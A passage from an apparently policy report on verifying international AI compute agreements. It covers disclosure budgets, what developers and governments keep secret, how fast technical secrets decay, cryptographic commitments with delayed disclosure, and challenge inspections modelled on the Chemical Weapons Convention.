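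### Scoring a package

The procedure for a single measure needs five more steps when an agreement combines several.

1. List what the recipient already holds, including public estimates, its own intelligence and the results of earlier checks.
2. Score every pair of measures together with that list. The nine main measures make 36 pairs. Then look for longer chains.
3. Score the answers from a whole year as if they arrived together.
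4. Set a budget for how many answers each recipient may get, and how exact they may be.
5. Limit how long recipients keep the answers and with whom they share them, then score again on the assumption that those limits fail.

For each secret, the package takes the highest score that any combination reaches. Equations help with the longer chains, because they show which values a rival could calculate from others. The chain for the example cluster comes from this one:

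chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation = 6 × active weights × tokens

When several values are linked by a known relationship, a rival that knows all but one can calculate the last. For each relationship, negotiators can mark the values that are already public and those that each measure would add, then count how many remain unknown. This works only for relationships that someone has thought of, so the inspected state should also have its own analysts try to recover secrets from a realistic set of outputs.

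### A budget for repeated answers

Differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy, gives a formal model for the budget. It applies to answers that contain deliberate randomness. Take two versions of a secret, x and x′, that the rival should find hard to tell apart. An answer satisfies the definition with a privacy cost of ε if, for every possible reply a,

P(a given x) ≤ e^ε × P(a given x′)

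and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. One reply can then change the rival's odds between the two versions by a factor of at most e^ε. Under the composition rule, the costs of separate answers add up:

total cost ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Random noise can hide a short experiment from a rival but fail to hide a long run, because the rival can combine many noisy answers. Suppose inspectors ask every week whether a large job is running, and software answers truthfully 62% of the time and falsely otherwise. Each answer has a privacy loss of about 0.5, which is the natural logarithm of the most it can multiply a rival's odds. A rival that began with even odds could become at most 62% sure about an experiment that lasted one week. But a 90-day run affects about 13 weekly answers, so the total privacy loss is 6.5 and the odds could reach 665 to 1.

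To keep the odds for the long run below 3 to 1, the software could give the true answer only about 52% of the time. Answers that unreliable would be useless to inspectors who need to know whether the run took place. The budget therefore works better for incidental details than for the compliance answer, which the agreement exists to disclose. Operators can also use less of the budget by giving the same noisy answer whenever inspectors repeat a question, because a copy adds no information.

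Exact answers need a different budget because they contain no randomness. One answer can rule out a version of the secret completely, and no finite ε describes that. Negotiators can count bits instead, as they would for a single measure. Each yes/no answer can at most double a rival's chance of guessing a secret, but twenty answers could turn a one-in-a-million guess into a near certainty.

Neither budget measures how valuable a secret is. The budgets also cover only the answers that negotiators count, so they miss what a late reply, a refusal or the choice of questions reveals. If two recipients pool their answers, their budgets add up, whatever the agreement allowed each of them. A cheat who knows that the inspectors have used up their questions can then begin the forbidden run.

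The size of the budget is partly a political choice. Daley recounts that in the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each inspection would have given both assurance and a chance to spy, and neither number came from a seismologist's calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

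Retention limits would reduce what later tools can recover, but a state cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy of a file. It is safer to keep detailed readings on site under a commitment, as with chip telemetry. Each later test of those readings with a new detector would then count against the budget.

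## What developers and governments each guard most

The scores so far treat a developer and its government as one party. But the developer owns most of the secrets while the government signs the agreement, and they may disagree about which secret would be worst to lose. Neither publishes a ranking, so the closest evidence comes from disputes over rules that make AI companies report to a regulator or the public. Companies that fight such rules have to explain what they object to and why.

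### Quarterly reports to the US government

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that companies report their largest AI projects every quarter. According to the Federal Register (2024), the rule would have covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as well as clusters with both a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. The example cluster's run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would have counted. The cluster itself is roughly at the speed threshold when measured at 16-bit precision and well above it at 8-bit.

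A company would have emailed the bureau about any large training runs or clusters, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, which look for dangerous behaviour and other flaws. The executive order behind the proposal also called for the location and total computing power of each large cluster. The bureau could have added questions, but its list did not mention architecture, data mixture or costs.

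Three trade groups complained mostly about the workload. The bureau expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) calls this estimate too low, because engineers, lawyers and the teams that forecast customers' demand for computing would all have to contribute. The Chamber wanted one report a year and wrote only one paragraph about secrecy.

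CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) and SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also start with the workload but cover security in more detail. Both groups object to filing by email. SIIA warns that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately is risky, because an intruder who gets into the inbox would find both. Both groups ask the bureau to collect only what it needs. CCIA and the Chamber want the reports exempted from Freedom of Information Act requests, and SIIA asks the bureau to clarify whether they would be.

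None of the three groups named an item that the government should not see. Developers had some idea of what the bureau would ask, because it had already sent them a mandatory survey in January 2024. The workload argument is not very convincing, because 333 hours is about two months of one person's time, and a company that can fill a 100,000-chip cluster could spare ten times that. The letters are therefore weak evidence of what developers hide from their own government, but they suggest that developers worry about hackers, competitors and anyone who files a records request.

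Some commenters wanted less reporting, but the Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* recommended fuller reports on red-team tests and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies.

The rule never took effect. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order it would have implemented. A new order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

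### Who sees what under the EU form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's form for describing a model, the *Model Documentation Form*, marks each item for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office (the Commission's regulator for these models), national authorities, and customers that build products on the model. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already divided the items this way.

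The form is in effect an official ranking of secrets by who receives them. The table applies it to the example laboratory, which trained its model on about 52 trillion tokens.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of architecture | General description | General description | General description |
| Kinds of data, broad origin and processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
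| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶, the order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | 5.2 × 10¹³ tokens | 5 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Length of training | 90 days, 9 million chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
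| Training steps and reasons for design choices | Short description | Short description | Nothing |

Customers get their items on the form without asking, and the developer normally has to answer their further questions within 14 days. The authorities get theirs only if the AI Office requests them. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Officials must keep the answers confidential. The form does not require the training code, the data itself or a copy of the weights.

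Customers probably get so little about the recipe because some of them also compete with the developer. The difference between the two kinds of authority is harder to interpret. National authorities mainly supervise products built on someone else's model, so they may get rounder numbers because they need less detail rather than because the drafters trusted them less.

The AI Office gets enough to settle the dispute over the example cluster's utilisation:

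(3.1 × 10²⁶) ÷ (9 × 10⁶ chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵) ≈ 40%

If the same answers reached a rival state, they would score 2 for hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency, architecture and data mixture.

National authorities could estimate the compute more precisely than the drafters may have intended, because they receive the energy use to two significant figures. The example cluster's computing equipment would use about 2.3 × 10⁵ megawatt-hours over the run. At 1,050 watts per chip, that is about 219 million chip-hours. An authority that knew the chip type and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, probably to within a factor of 1.4. Rounding the compute to an order of magnitude therefore protects little unless the developer rounds the energy that way too.

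### Training data in California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a much more specific objection. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to the public in the state. The summary covers where the data came from, how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group that supports the law, notes that developers do not have to publish weights or source code. Nor does the law expressly require a searchable list of individual works, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out.

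xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague.

On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win but, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had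 not published a decision by 28 November, so the March ruling stands for now.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries under the law. They may consider their data less distinctive than xAI does, or they may have found that a summary can be vague enough to reveal little. Such a summary would score 1 or 2 for data mixture, depending on how much detail it gives.

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, gives developers more protection. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them remove trade secrets and details that would weaken cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 would also have let developers redact the public copies of their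 safety documents, but the state's attorney general could have requested copies with only the redactions that federal law requires.

### Energy figures in Europe

The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to make data centre operators report figures such as energy and water use. The Commission proposed publishing only figures combined across many sites. In January 2024, technology companies cited commercial interests and asked it to go further by treating all information on individual data centres as confidential, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*.

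Technology companies largely got the secrecy they wanted in the final EU rules. The Commission and member states must keep "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" confidential, so the public cannot obtain the figures even through freedom of information requests. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* sets Microsoft's proposed wording beside the Commission's and highlights the phrases they share.

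The directive already exempted trade secrets from publication, as Covington's *The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and Its Impact on Datacenters* (2025) explains. Under the new clause, an operator no longer has to show that a particular figure is a trade secret. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause, according to Joyner and Schmidt's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026).

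Operators fought to keep the figures from being published, though they still have to send them to the authorities. Competitors could use a site's energy total to estimate its running costs and capacity. But the total reveals fairly little. A monthly total for the example cluster scored only 1 for site and capacity and 1 for hardware efficiency. So how hard companies fight over an item is a poor guide to how much it exposes.

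### Secrecy, cost and copyright

A company's requests are often a better clue to its motive than the reasons it gives. A company that finds reporting too much work should ask for fewer reports, since confidentiality would not reduce the work, whereas one that fears competitors should ask for confidentiality. The American trade groups asked for both fewer reports and confidentiality. The European data centre operators accepted the duty to report and asked only for confidentiality, so the workload was probably not their main concern. They may have worried more about bad publicity than about competitors, since figures on water and electricity use can turn local residents against a site.

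xAI's motive is harder to identify. A published summary could help a competitor, but it could also help an author or artist who suspects that xAI used their work. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who could use a dataset's source and collection dates to check whether Grok, xAI's model, had trained on a drawing. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming material it took from other people as its own trade secret. That may be unfair to xAI, because a selection of public documents can be valuable even if each document belongs to someone else. Still, copyright claims would give a developer a reason to resist the law even if its data mixture were quite ordinary.

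A confidential filing to a regulator would help separate these motives. A developer that feared only competitors should accept it, but one that feared copyright claims might still refuse, because a court could order the company or the regulator to produce the document. An agreement between states could reduce the fear of copyright claims by barring the use of verification records in private lawsuits, although each state would need to write that into its own law.

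### What governments want to hide

What a government asks its own companies is a fair guide to what it would want to know about a rival, and therefore what it would want to hide from one. The Commerce Department wanted to know which companies could build powerful models, where their clusters were, who held the weights, how well the companies protected them and what dangerous abilities their tests had found. It needed this to judge whether American defence manufacturers could rely on the models and whether adversaries could steal or misuse them. It had much less use for information about a developer's costs or choice of training data.

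Governments also guard information that no single company holds, such as the country's total computing capacity. Each developer knows the capacity of its own clusters, but only the state can add up all of them, including military and intelligence sites. A company loses little if a foreign government learns the national total, but its own government may consider this a serious loss. A site's address is also more sensitive for the government than for the operator, because a rival state could use it for targeting, while the operator may have already announced it.

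A national chip count can also show how many of a country's chips came from abroad, and so how far it depends on foreign suppliers. A rival could use this to decide which exports to restrict. A January 2025 US order, available through GovInfo, aimed to prevent a related kind of dependence, on other countries' infrastructure for developing and running powerful AI.

The United States has also treated weights as a strategic asset. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the first US rule to restrict exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold. The rule also covered chips, and the government later abandoned it, so it is only modest evidence of how highly the United States ranks weights, and it does not show how other governments rank them.

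Developers and governments differ most over know-how. A developer loses its advantage if any competitor, even a domestic one, acquires its know-how. Its government may not mind, and may even benefit, if that know-how spreads among domestic companies. Their interests align when the know-how could spread abroad, especially under a compute limit.

### One's own regulator and a rival state

Several AI companies now support outside audits, including audits by evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. These evaluators might read training logs and code, which scored 3 or 4 for several secrets when the readers were inspectors from a rival state. Companies can tolerate this because they can vet the evaluator, sign a confidentiality agreement and sue if the evaluator breaks it, but these safeguards wouldn't work against a foreign intelligence service.

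Domestic regulators have similar limits. European officials have a legal duty to protect trade secrets, and the Commerce Department would have had to treat companies' answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act. A company that thinks a law goes too far can go to court, as xAI did. Companies' acceptance of a domestic rule is therefore very weak evidence of what they would accept from inspectors sent by a rival.

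Information that a developer gives its own government can still reach a foreign one if someone breaks into the regulator's files. SIIA cited recent breaches of information held by the American government when it asked for better storage. If a developer reports the exact compute behind a released model to its own regulator, the rival state's score for algorithmic efficiency is therefore 0/2.

China already has broad powers to inspect its own developers. Article 19 of its 2023 interim rules on generative AI requires companies that offer it to the public to cooperate with official inspections. On request, they must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. These disclosures go beyond what AB 2013 makes developers publish, but the rules give no reason to think Beijing would let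 American inspectors ask the same questions.

A government that knows its developers' data and algorithms can check a declaration under a verification agreement before submitting it, but it can also more easily organise a false one. The American government may instead know too little, because it can declare only what its companies tell it. In May 2026 President Trump dropped a draft order on AI and cybersecurity, and Axios (2026) reported that future government access to the leading models remained unsettled.

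Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, let anyone download their models' weights. Giving inspectors those weights would expose nothing new, and most of the architecture is public too. The developer may still guard its training data, its code and any unreleased models. A rule that gave inspectors access to the weights of released models would therefore expose almost nothing secret of DeepSeek's but could expose a closed American developer's main product, even though the wording would be the same for both.

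### The two rankings

No developer or government has stated the full rankings below. They are inferences, and the last column gives whatever direct evidence supports them.

| Secret | How closely a developer guards it | How closely a government guards it | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and weights | High, unless it publishes the weights | High | American export rule on weights, since abandoned |
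| Algorithmic efficiency | High | Medium, or high under a compute limit | EU form keeps training compute from customers |
| Architecture and recipe | High | Medium, or high under a compute limit | EU form keeps the details from customers |
| Data mixture | High | Low | xAI's lawsuit |
| Customer data | High | Low, unless the state is a customer | None in these disputes |
| Hardware efficiency | Medium | Medium, or high for home-grown chips | EU dispute over energy figures |
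| Site and capacity | Low, or medium for future plans | High | Indirect: the Commerce Department's questions |

Customer data ranks high for developers because a leak could breach contracts and drive customers away. A company that sells computing but develops no models would probably rank customer data and hardware efficiency first and care little about training recipes.

Combining the rankings with the earlier scores shows which measures both developers and governments could accept. The table assumes that each would refuse any measure that scores 2 or more on a secret it ranks high. It applies this test to the example cluster under a compute limit, with a rival state as the recipient. It also assumes that the laboratory has released its model, except where inspectors copy the weights.

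| Measure | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Short declaration of a large, visible site | Accepts | Accepts |
| Exact chip count, power supply and network design | Accepts | Refuses |
| Monthly electricity total | Probably accepts | Probably accepts |
| Site load every minute, with a chip count | Refuses | Refuses |
| Exact training compute | Refuses | Refuses |
| Compute band from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ | Accepts | Accepts |
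| Random samples of training data | Refuses | Accepts |
| Inspectors read the code | Refuses | Refuses |
| Inspectors copy the weights of an unreleased model | Refuses | Refuses |
| Sealed rerun with a yes/no answer | Accepts if it trusts the seal | Accepts if it trusts the seal |

The monthly total might expose sensitive information. If a site ran only one job, a rival that also knew the chip count could estimate the run's compute from three high monthly totals. The estimate would be less certain if the site also did other work.

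Inspecting random samples of training data creates a conflict between a government and its developers. A government that wanted to keep inspectors away from its sites might offer them its companies' data instead, because the developers would suffer nearly all of the harm. Developers would therefore have good reason to want a say in the negotiations, though their government could fairly suspect them of exaggerating the danger.

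The exact chip count is the opposite case. A compute limit could hardly work without one, so the government would have to accept a count at some sites. This would harm it least at large commercial sites. An official figure for the example cluster would add little to the rough estimate a rival's military could make from outside, as long as the count excluded sites that also do secret work for the state.

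## How fast secrets lose value, and disclosure after a delay

A developer that refuses to disclose its exact training compute today might agree to disclose it in a year, because technical information often loses value quickly. Delaying disclosure could therefore let inspectors see details that are too sensitive to share when new, but it also makes any evidence of cheating less useful.

### How rivals catch up

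Secrets spread when researchers talk to friends at other companies or change employers. Rivals also reconstruct methods from public hints. According to Epoch AI, the academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 knew only the broad outline of its design, not the exact architecture or how Google DeepMind had trained it. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. A rival that knows a method still has to train a model with it, which may take another three months.

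A secret can also lose its value without anyone learning it, when a newer method works better. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out the key advances and close the gap. A secret may therefore hold its value for a while and then lose it suddenly.

Some advantages seem to last longer. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that some developers consistently got more capability from the same compute. However, they treated each developer's advantage as constant, so their results cannot show how fast it fades. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that an innovation might not spread because it depends on private data or suits only one company's combination of models and hardware.

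### How far open models lag

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some evidence of how quickly others catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

For each day, the analysts took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the leading model. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. It scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

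Other comparisons give broadly similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that one open model matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

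The lag measures how long an open model takes to achieve similar benchmark results, so it is a reasonable guide to how long a released model's capabilities remain exclusive but a poor guide to how long a training method stays secret. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, with about an eleventh of the training compute if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. Moonshot may have done this without knowing how OpenAI trained GPT-5, either by finding better methods of its own or by training on the outputs of stronger models.

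The true gap may also be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that a model trained to copy another's visible behaviour is known to do much worse on long tasks. The lag is also measured between release dates, but a developer may have used a secret method for months before releasing its model.

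### A simple decay model

Suppose a laboratory discloses a method after a delay, and its rival has meanwhile been improving its own methods. The efficiency edge that the rival could still gain is

edge left = E ÷ g^(m/12)

E is the edge at the start, g is the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, and m is the delay in months. The edge halves every

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months

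The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves in about 7.6 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and in 4.6 months if they improve sixfold. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

The table applies the model to the example laboratory's 3.2-fold edge and to an unusually large 30-fold edge. Once the remaining edge falls below 1, the rival's own methods are better than the secret ones.

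| Delay | 3.2-fold edge, 3 times a year | 3.2-fold edge, 6 times a year | 30-fold edge, 3 times a year | 30-fold edge, 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | 17 | 12 |
| 12 months | 1.1 | None | 10 | 5 |
| 24 months | None | None | 3.3 | None |

A delay of 12 months would probably be enough for the example laboratory, but not for one with a breakthrough. The result also depends heavily on the rate of progress. If progress were 1.6-fold a year, the lowest estimate in the earlier comparison, the edge would take 18 months to halve, and the 3.2-fold edge would still be 1.3-fold after two years.

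The model assumes that the rival's new methods replace the disclosed one, but they might work alongside it. If the laboratory's advantage came from cleaner data, a rival with a better architecture could use the same cleaning method and perhaps still gain the full factor of 3.2. The table's figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

### What stays sensitive

Developers still build on the transformer architecture, published in 2017. A laboratory that had kept it secret would still have had a lot to lose by disclosing it two years later. Nobody can be sure in advance which part of a recipe will stay valuable for this long.

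A saboteur can use a site's layout until the operator rebuilds the site, and a security weakness until the operator repairs it. Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Information about military work at a site may stay sensitive as long as the work continues, and could become more valuable in a crisis. Personal data can still harm people decades after it is disclosed.

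The scores below assume a 3.2-fold edge and improvement of 3 times a year. Each is for the secret that the information exposes most.

| Information | Score at once | Score after 24 months | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compute behind a released model | 2 | 0 | Rivals' own progress |
| Settings and fixes in a training log | 3 | 1, or 3 if new models still use them | New designs |
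| Training code | 4 | 2, or 4 if new models still use it | New designs |
| Site layout and weak points | 4 | 4 | Rebuilding or repair |
| Military use of a site | 4 | 4 | The end of that use |
| Customers' messages | 4 | 4 | Nothing |

Releasing everything after the same delay would therefore protect some secrets badly. Trade secret law ties protection to events instead of dates. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that trade secrets, unlike patents, have no expiry date. But according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information cannot be a trade secret if people already know it or can readily find it out. Similarly, an agreement could release the training record of a model once open models had matched its capability, or on a set date if they had not matched it by then.

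### Committing now and opening later

If the laboratory simply kept its records for a year, it could rewrite them before anyone looked. A cryptographic commitment prevents this.

1. The laboratory divides the record into parts, such as one for each training step, and adds a long random number to each.
2. It computes a fingerprint of each part. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair and repeats this until one fingerprint is left.
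3. It gives that last fingerprint to the inspecting party, which notes the date.
4. On the agreed day, it hands over the parts due for release with their random numbers. Inspectors recompute the fingerprints and check that they lead to the one they hold.

Without the random numbers, a rival could work out a secret value by guessing. A compute total between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, rounded to two significant figures, has only 90 possible values, so the rival could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. Combining the fingerprints in pairs lets the laboratory reveal one entry without revealing the rest. For the example run's million training steps, inspectors would need only about 20 other fingerprints to check one entry.

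Until the laboratory reveals the record, the commitment proves only that the laboratory has fixed its answer. The record may be false, and the fingerprint may not even have come from a training record. Once the laboratory reveals the record, inspectors can confirm that it is the one fixed at the time, but it could have been false from the start. They still have to check it against other evidence, as they would any training log, and account for the site's other chip-hours.

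*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to get some evidence during training that the trainer is telling the truth. The software fingerprints the weights and data at every step and replays a random selection of steps to check them. It added at most 19% to the training time of a model with 2 billion weights. The same overhead would extend the example run from 90 days to 107, though Liu and Sharma did not test anything near that size. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines but that the trainer supposedly cannot forge or alter. That may be good enough for research papers, but a state would have the means and motive to break it.

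### Precedents

Arms-control researchers have proposed similar arrangements for states that are reluctant to declare their weapons. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explores how states could commit early to a list of warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit at the outset to a complete declaration of its military sites and weapons, then reveal it in stages as diplomacy progresses. The paper applies this idea to North Korea.

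*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes letting each side challenge the other's past commitments and see selected entries. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could periodically show by satellite that certain missile silos are empty, using public random numbers to help choose the silos.

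These are proposals, and they support using commitments more than delay. The number of warheads in a bunker may change little in a year, so a late answer is still useful. The staged release for North Korea depends on relations improving, not on the information going out of date. The New START treaty is a closer precedent in practice. Under it, the United States and Russia exchanged recorded flight data from up to five missile launches a year, after the launches took place.

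Most patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing. If efficiency improves threefold each year, that delay would cut an efficiency edge to about a fifth. But a patent gives the inventor exclusive rights in return for publication, and a rival state is unlikely to offer anything similar. Delays can also vary with how sensitive the data is. The United States, for example, publishes census totals soon after each count but keeps individual answers closed for 72 years.

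### Too late to matter

The main objection to delayed disclosure is that fast progress, which makes secrets lose value, also makes a late finding of cheating useless. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by April 2026. Inspectors who opened GPT-5's training record after a year would be examining a model at least four versions behind the latest.

The decay model shows how serious the problem is by estimating how long a cheater's lead would last. If a state exceeds the compute limit by a factor of C, rivals that respect the limit will match its model once their algorithms have improved by the same factor. The formula that converted the laboratory's 3.2-fold edge into months of progress gives the time this takes, with C in place of 3.2.

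If a secret gives a 3.2-fold edge and a cheater's run is twice the limit, then with threefold progress a year the secret becomes harmless after about 13 months, but the cheater's lead lasts only 7.6 months. With sixfold progress a year, the periods are 8 months and 4.6 months. Faster progress shortens both periods in the same proportion, so the lead still ends before the secret is harmless.

In this model, C must be larger than E for a record to be harmless while the finding is still timely. For the example laboratory, the breach would have to exceed 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, which is more than its 100,000 chips could perform in 90 days even at full 8-bit speed. A developer with a smaller edge could disclose sooner, but it would have less reason to want a delay.

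The model may understate the problem, because it assumes that the cheater's lead fades. Epoch AI expects that companies with the best AI models will increasingly use them to speed up their own research, which could widen a lead. A forbidden AI model could also cause serious harm within days.

### Is a late answer still useful?

One reply is that inspectors don't have to catch a cheat in time to stop it if the prospect of being caught is enough to deter it. Cankaya cites a rule from cryptography research that cheating does not pay if

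chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Delay weakens this deterrent, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the chance of detection is 50% and a state gives a penalty one year away 90% of the weight of an immediate one. A two-year delay then reduces the expected penalty from 50% of the full penalty to about 40%. As with stored chip readings, inspectors could use newer detectors after the delay, but a thief could steal the records first.

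Deterrence fails if the state expects to be too powerful to punish by the time the record is disclosed. Delayed disclosure therefore deters modest breaches better than it deters an attempt to gain a decisive lead. A late finding may also be easier to deny, because after two years the operator may have replaced the chips that would show whether a mismatch came from a fault or from cheating.

Delayed disclosure is more clearly useful for confirming earlier declarations. Suppose a sealed monitor reported that ten runs complied. If the opened records agree, inspectors have more reason to trust the monitor. If one disagrees, they may discover a fault that has been hiding breaches. Matching records are weaker evidence about the current run, because a state could report honestly for years and cheat once the gain was large enough.

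The most effective way to make findings timely is to shorten the delay when inspectors suspect something. If a site's electricity load rose for ten days without a declared job to explain it, inspectors could ask the operator to open its committed log for those days immediately, while the rest of the log stayed closed. If those entries still contained secrets, the operator could open them in a sealed room. Because the operator had already committed to the log, it could not have changed the entries to fit the question.

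Opening delayed records early on suspicion only works if some other measure raises the suspicion promptly, so delayed records cannot replace quick checks such as power readings or yes/no answers. The inspecting state might also invent a suspicion to obtain secrets while they are still valuable. The agreement would have to define what evidence justifies early opening and how often a state may demand it.

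## Inspections on suspicion and how inspected states limit access

Opening a committed log early reveals only what the log covers. If a state suspects that its rival is hiding chips or running an undeclared job, it may need a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for these short-notice visits. It also gives the inspected state a right to managed access, which lets it limit what inspectors see as long as it addresses their concern another way.

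### The chemical weapons model

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the article in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and gives the detailed procedure in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

Any member may request an inspection of any place that another member controls. The request must state the type and size of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. Members should first ask the other member for an explanation, which it must give within 10 days, but they may request an inspection at any time.

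The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision.

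The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The table gives the latest times for an undeclared site, assuming exactly 12 hours' notice.

| Hours after the state learns the location | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | The team arrives in the country |
| 24 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts its own monitoring |
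| 120 | The team gets access to the site |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

Much of the delay comes from negotiating the perimeter. The requesting state proposes one at least 10 metres outside any building, and the inspected state may propose a different one as long as it encloses the whole of the first. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's perimeter applies, but that state must still give access to the area the requesting state asked for. Most declared sites have to open much sooner, within about 39 hours of the notice.

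While they wait, inspectors may take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They may also check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars.

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate what they may see. The inspected state may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- put covers over equipment and displays, including computers
- log off computers and turn off devices that show data
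- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings at random, or of rooms within a building
- in exceptional cases, let only one inspector enter a certain area.

Under the limit on samples, a laboratory reports only whether a banned substance is present, much as a sealed monitor gives only a yes/no answer. A full chemical analysis could reveal a company's whole process.

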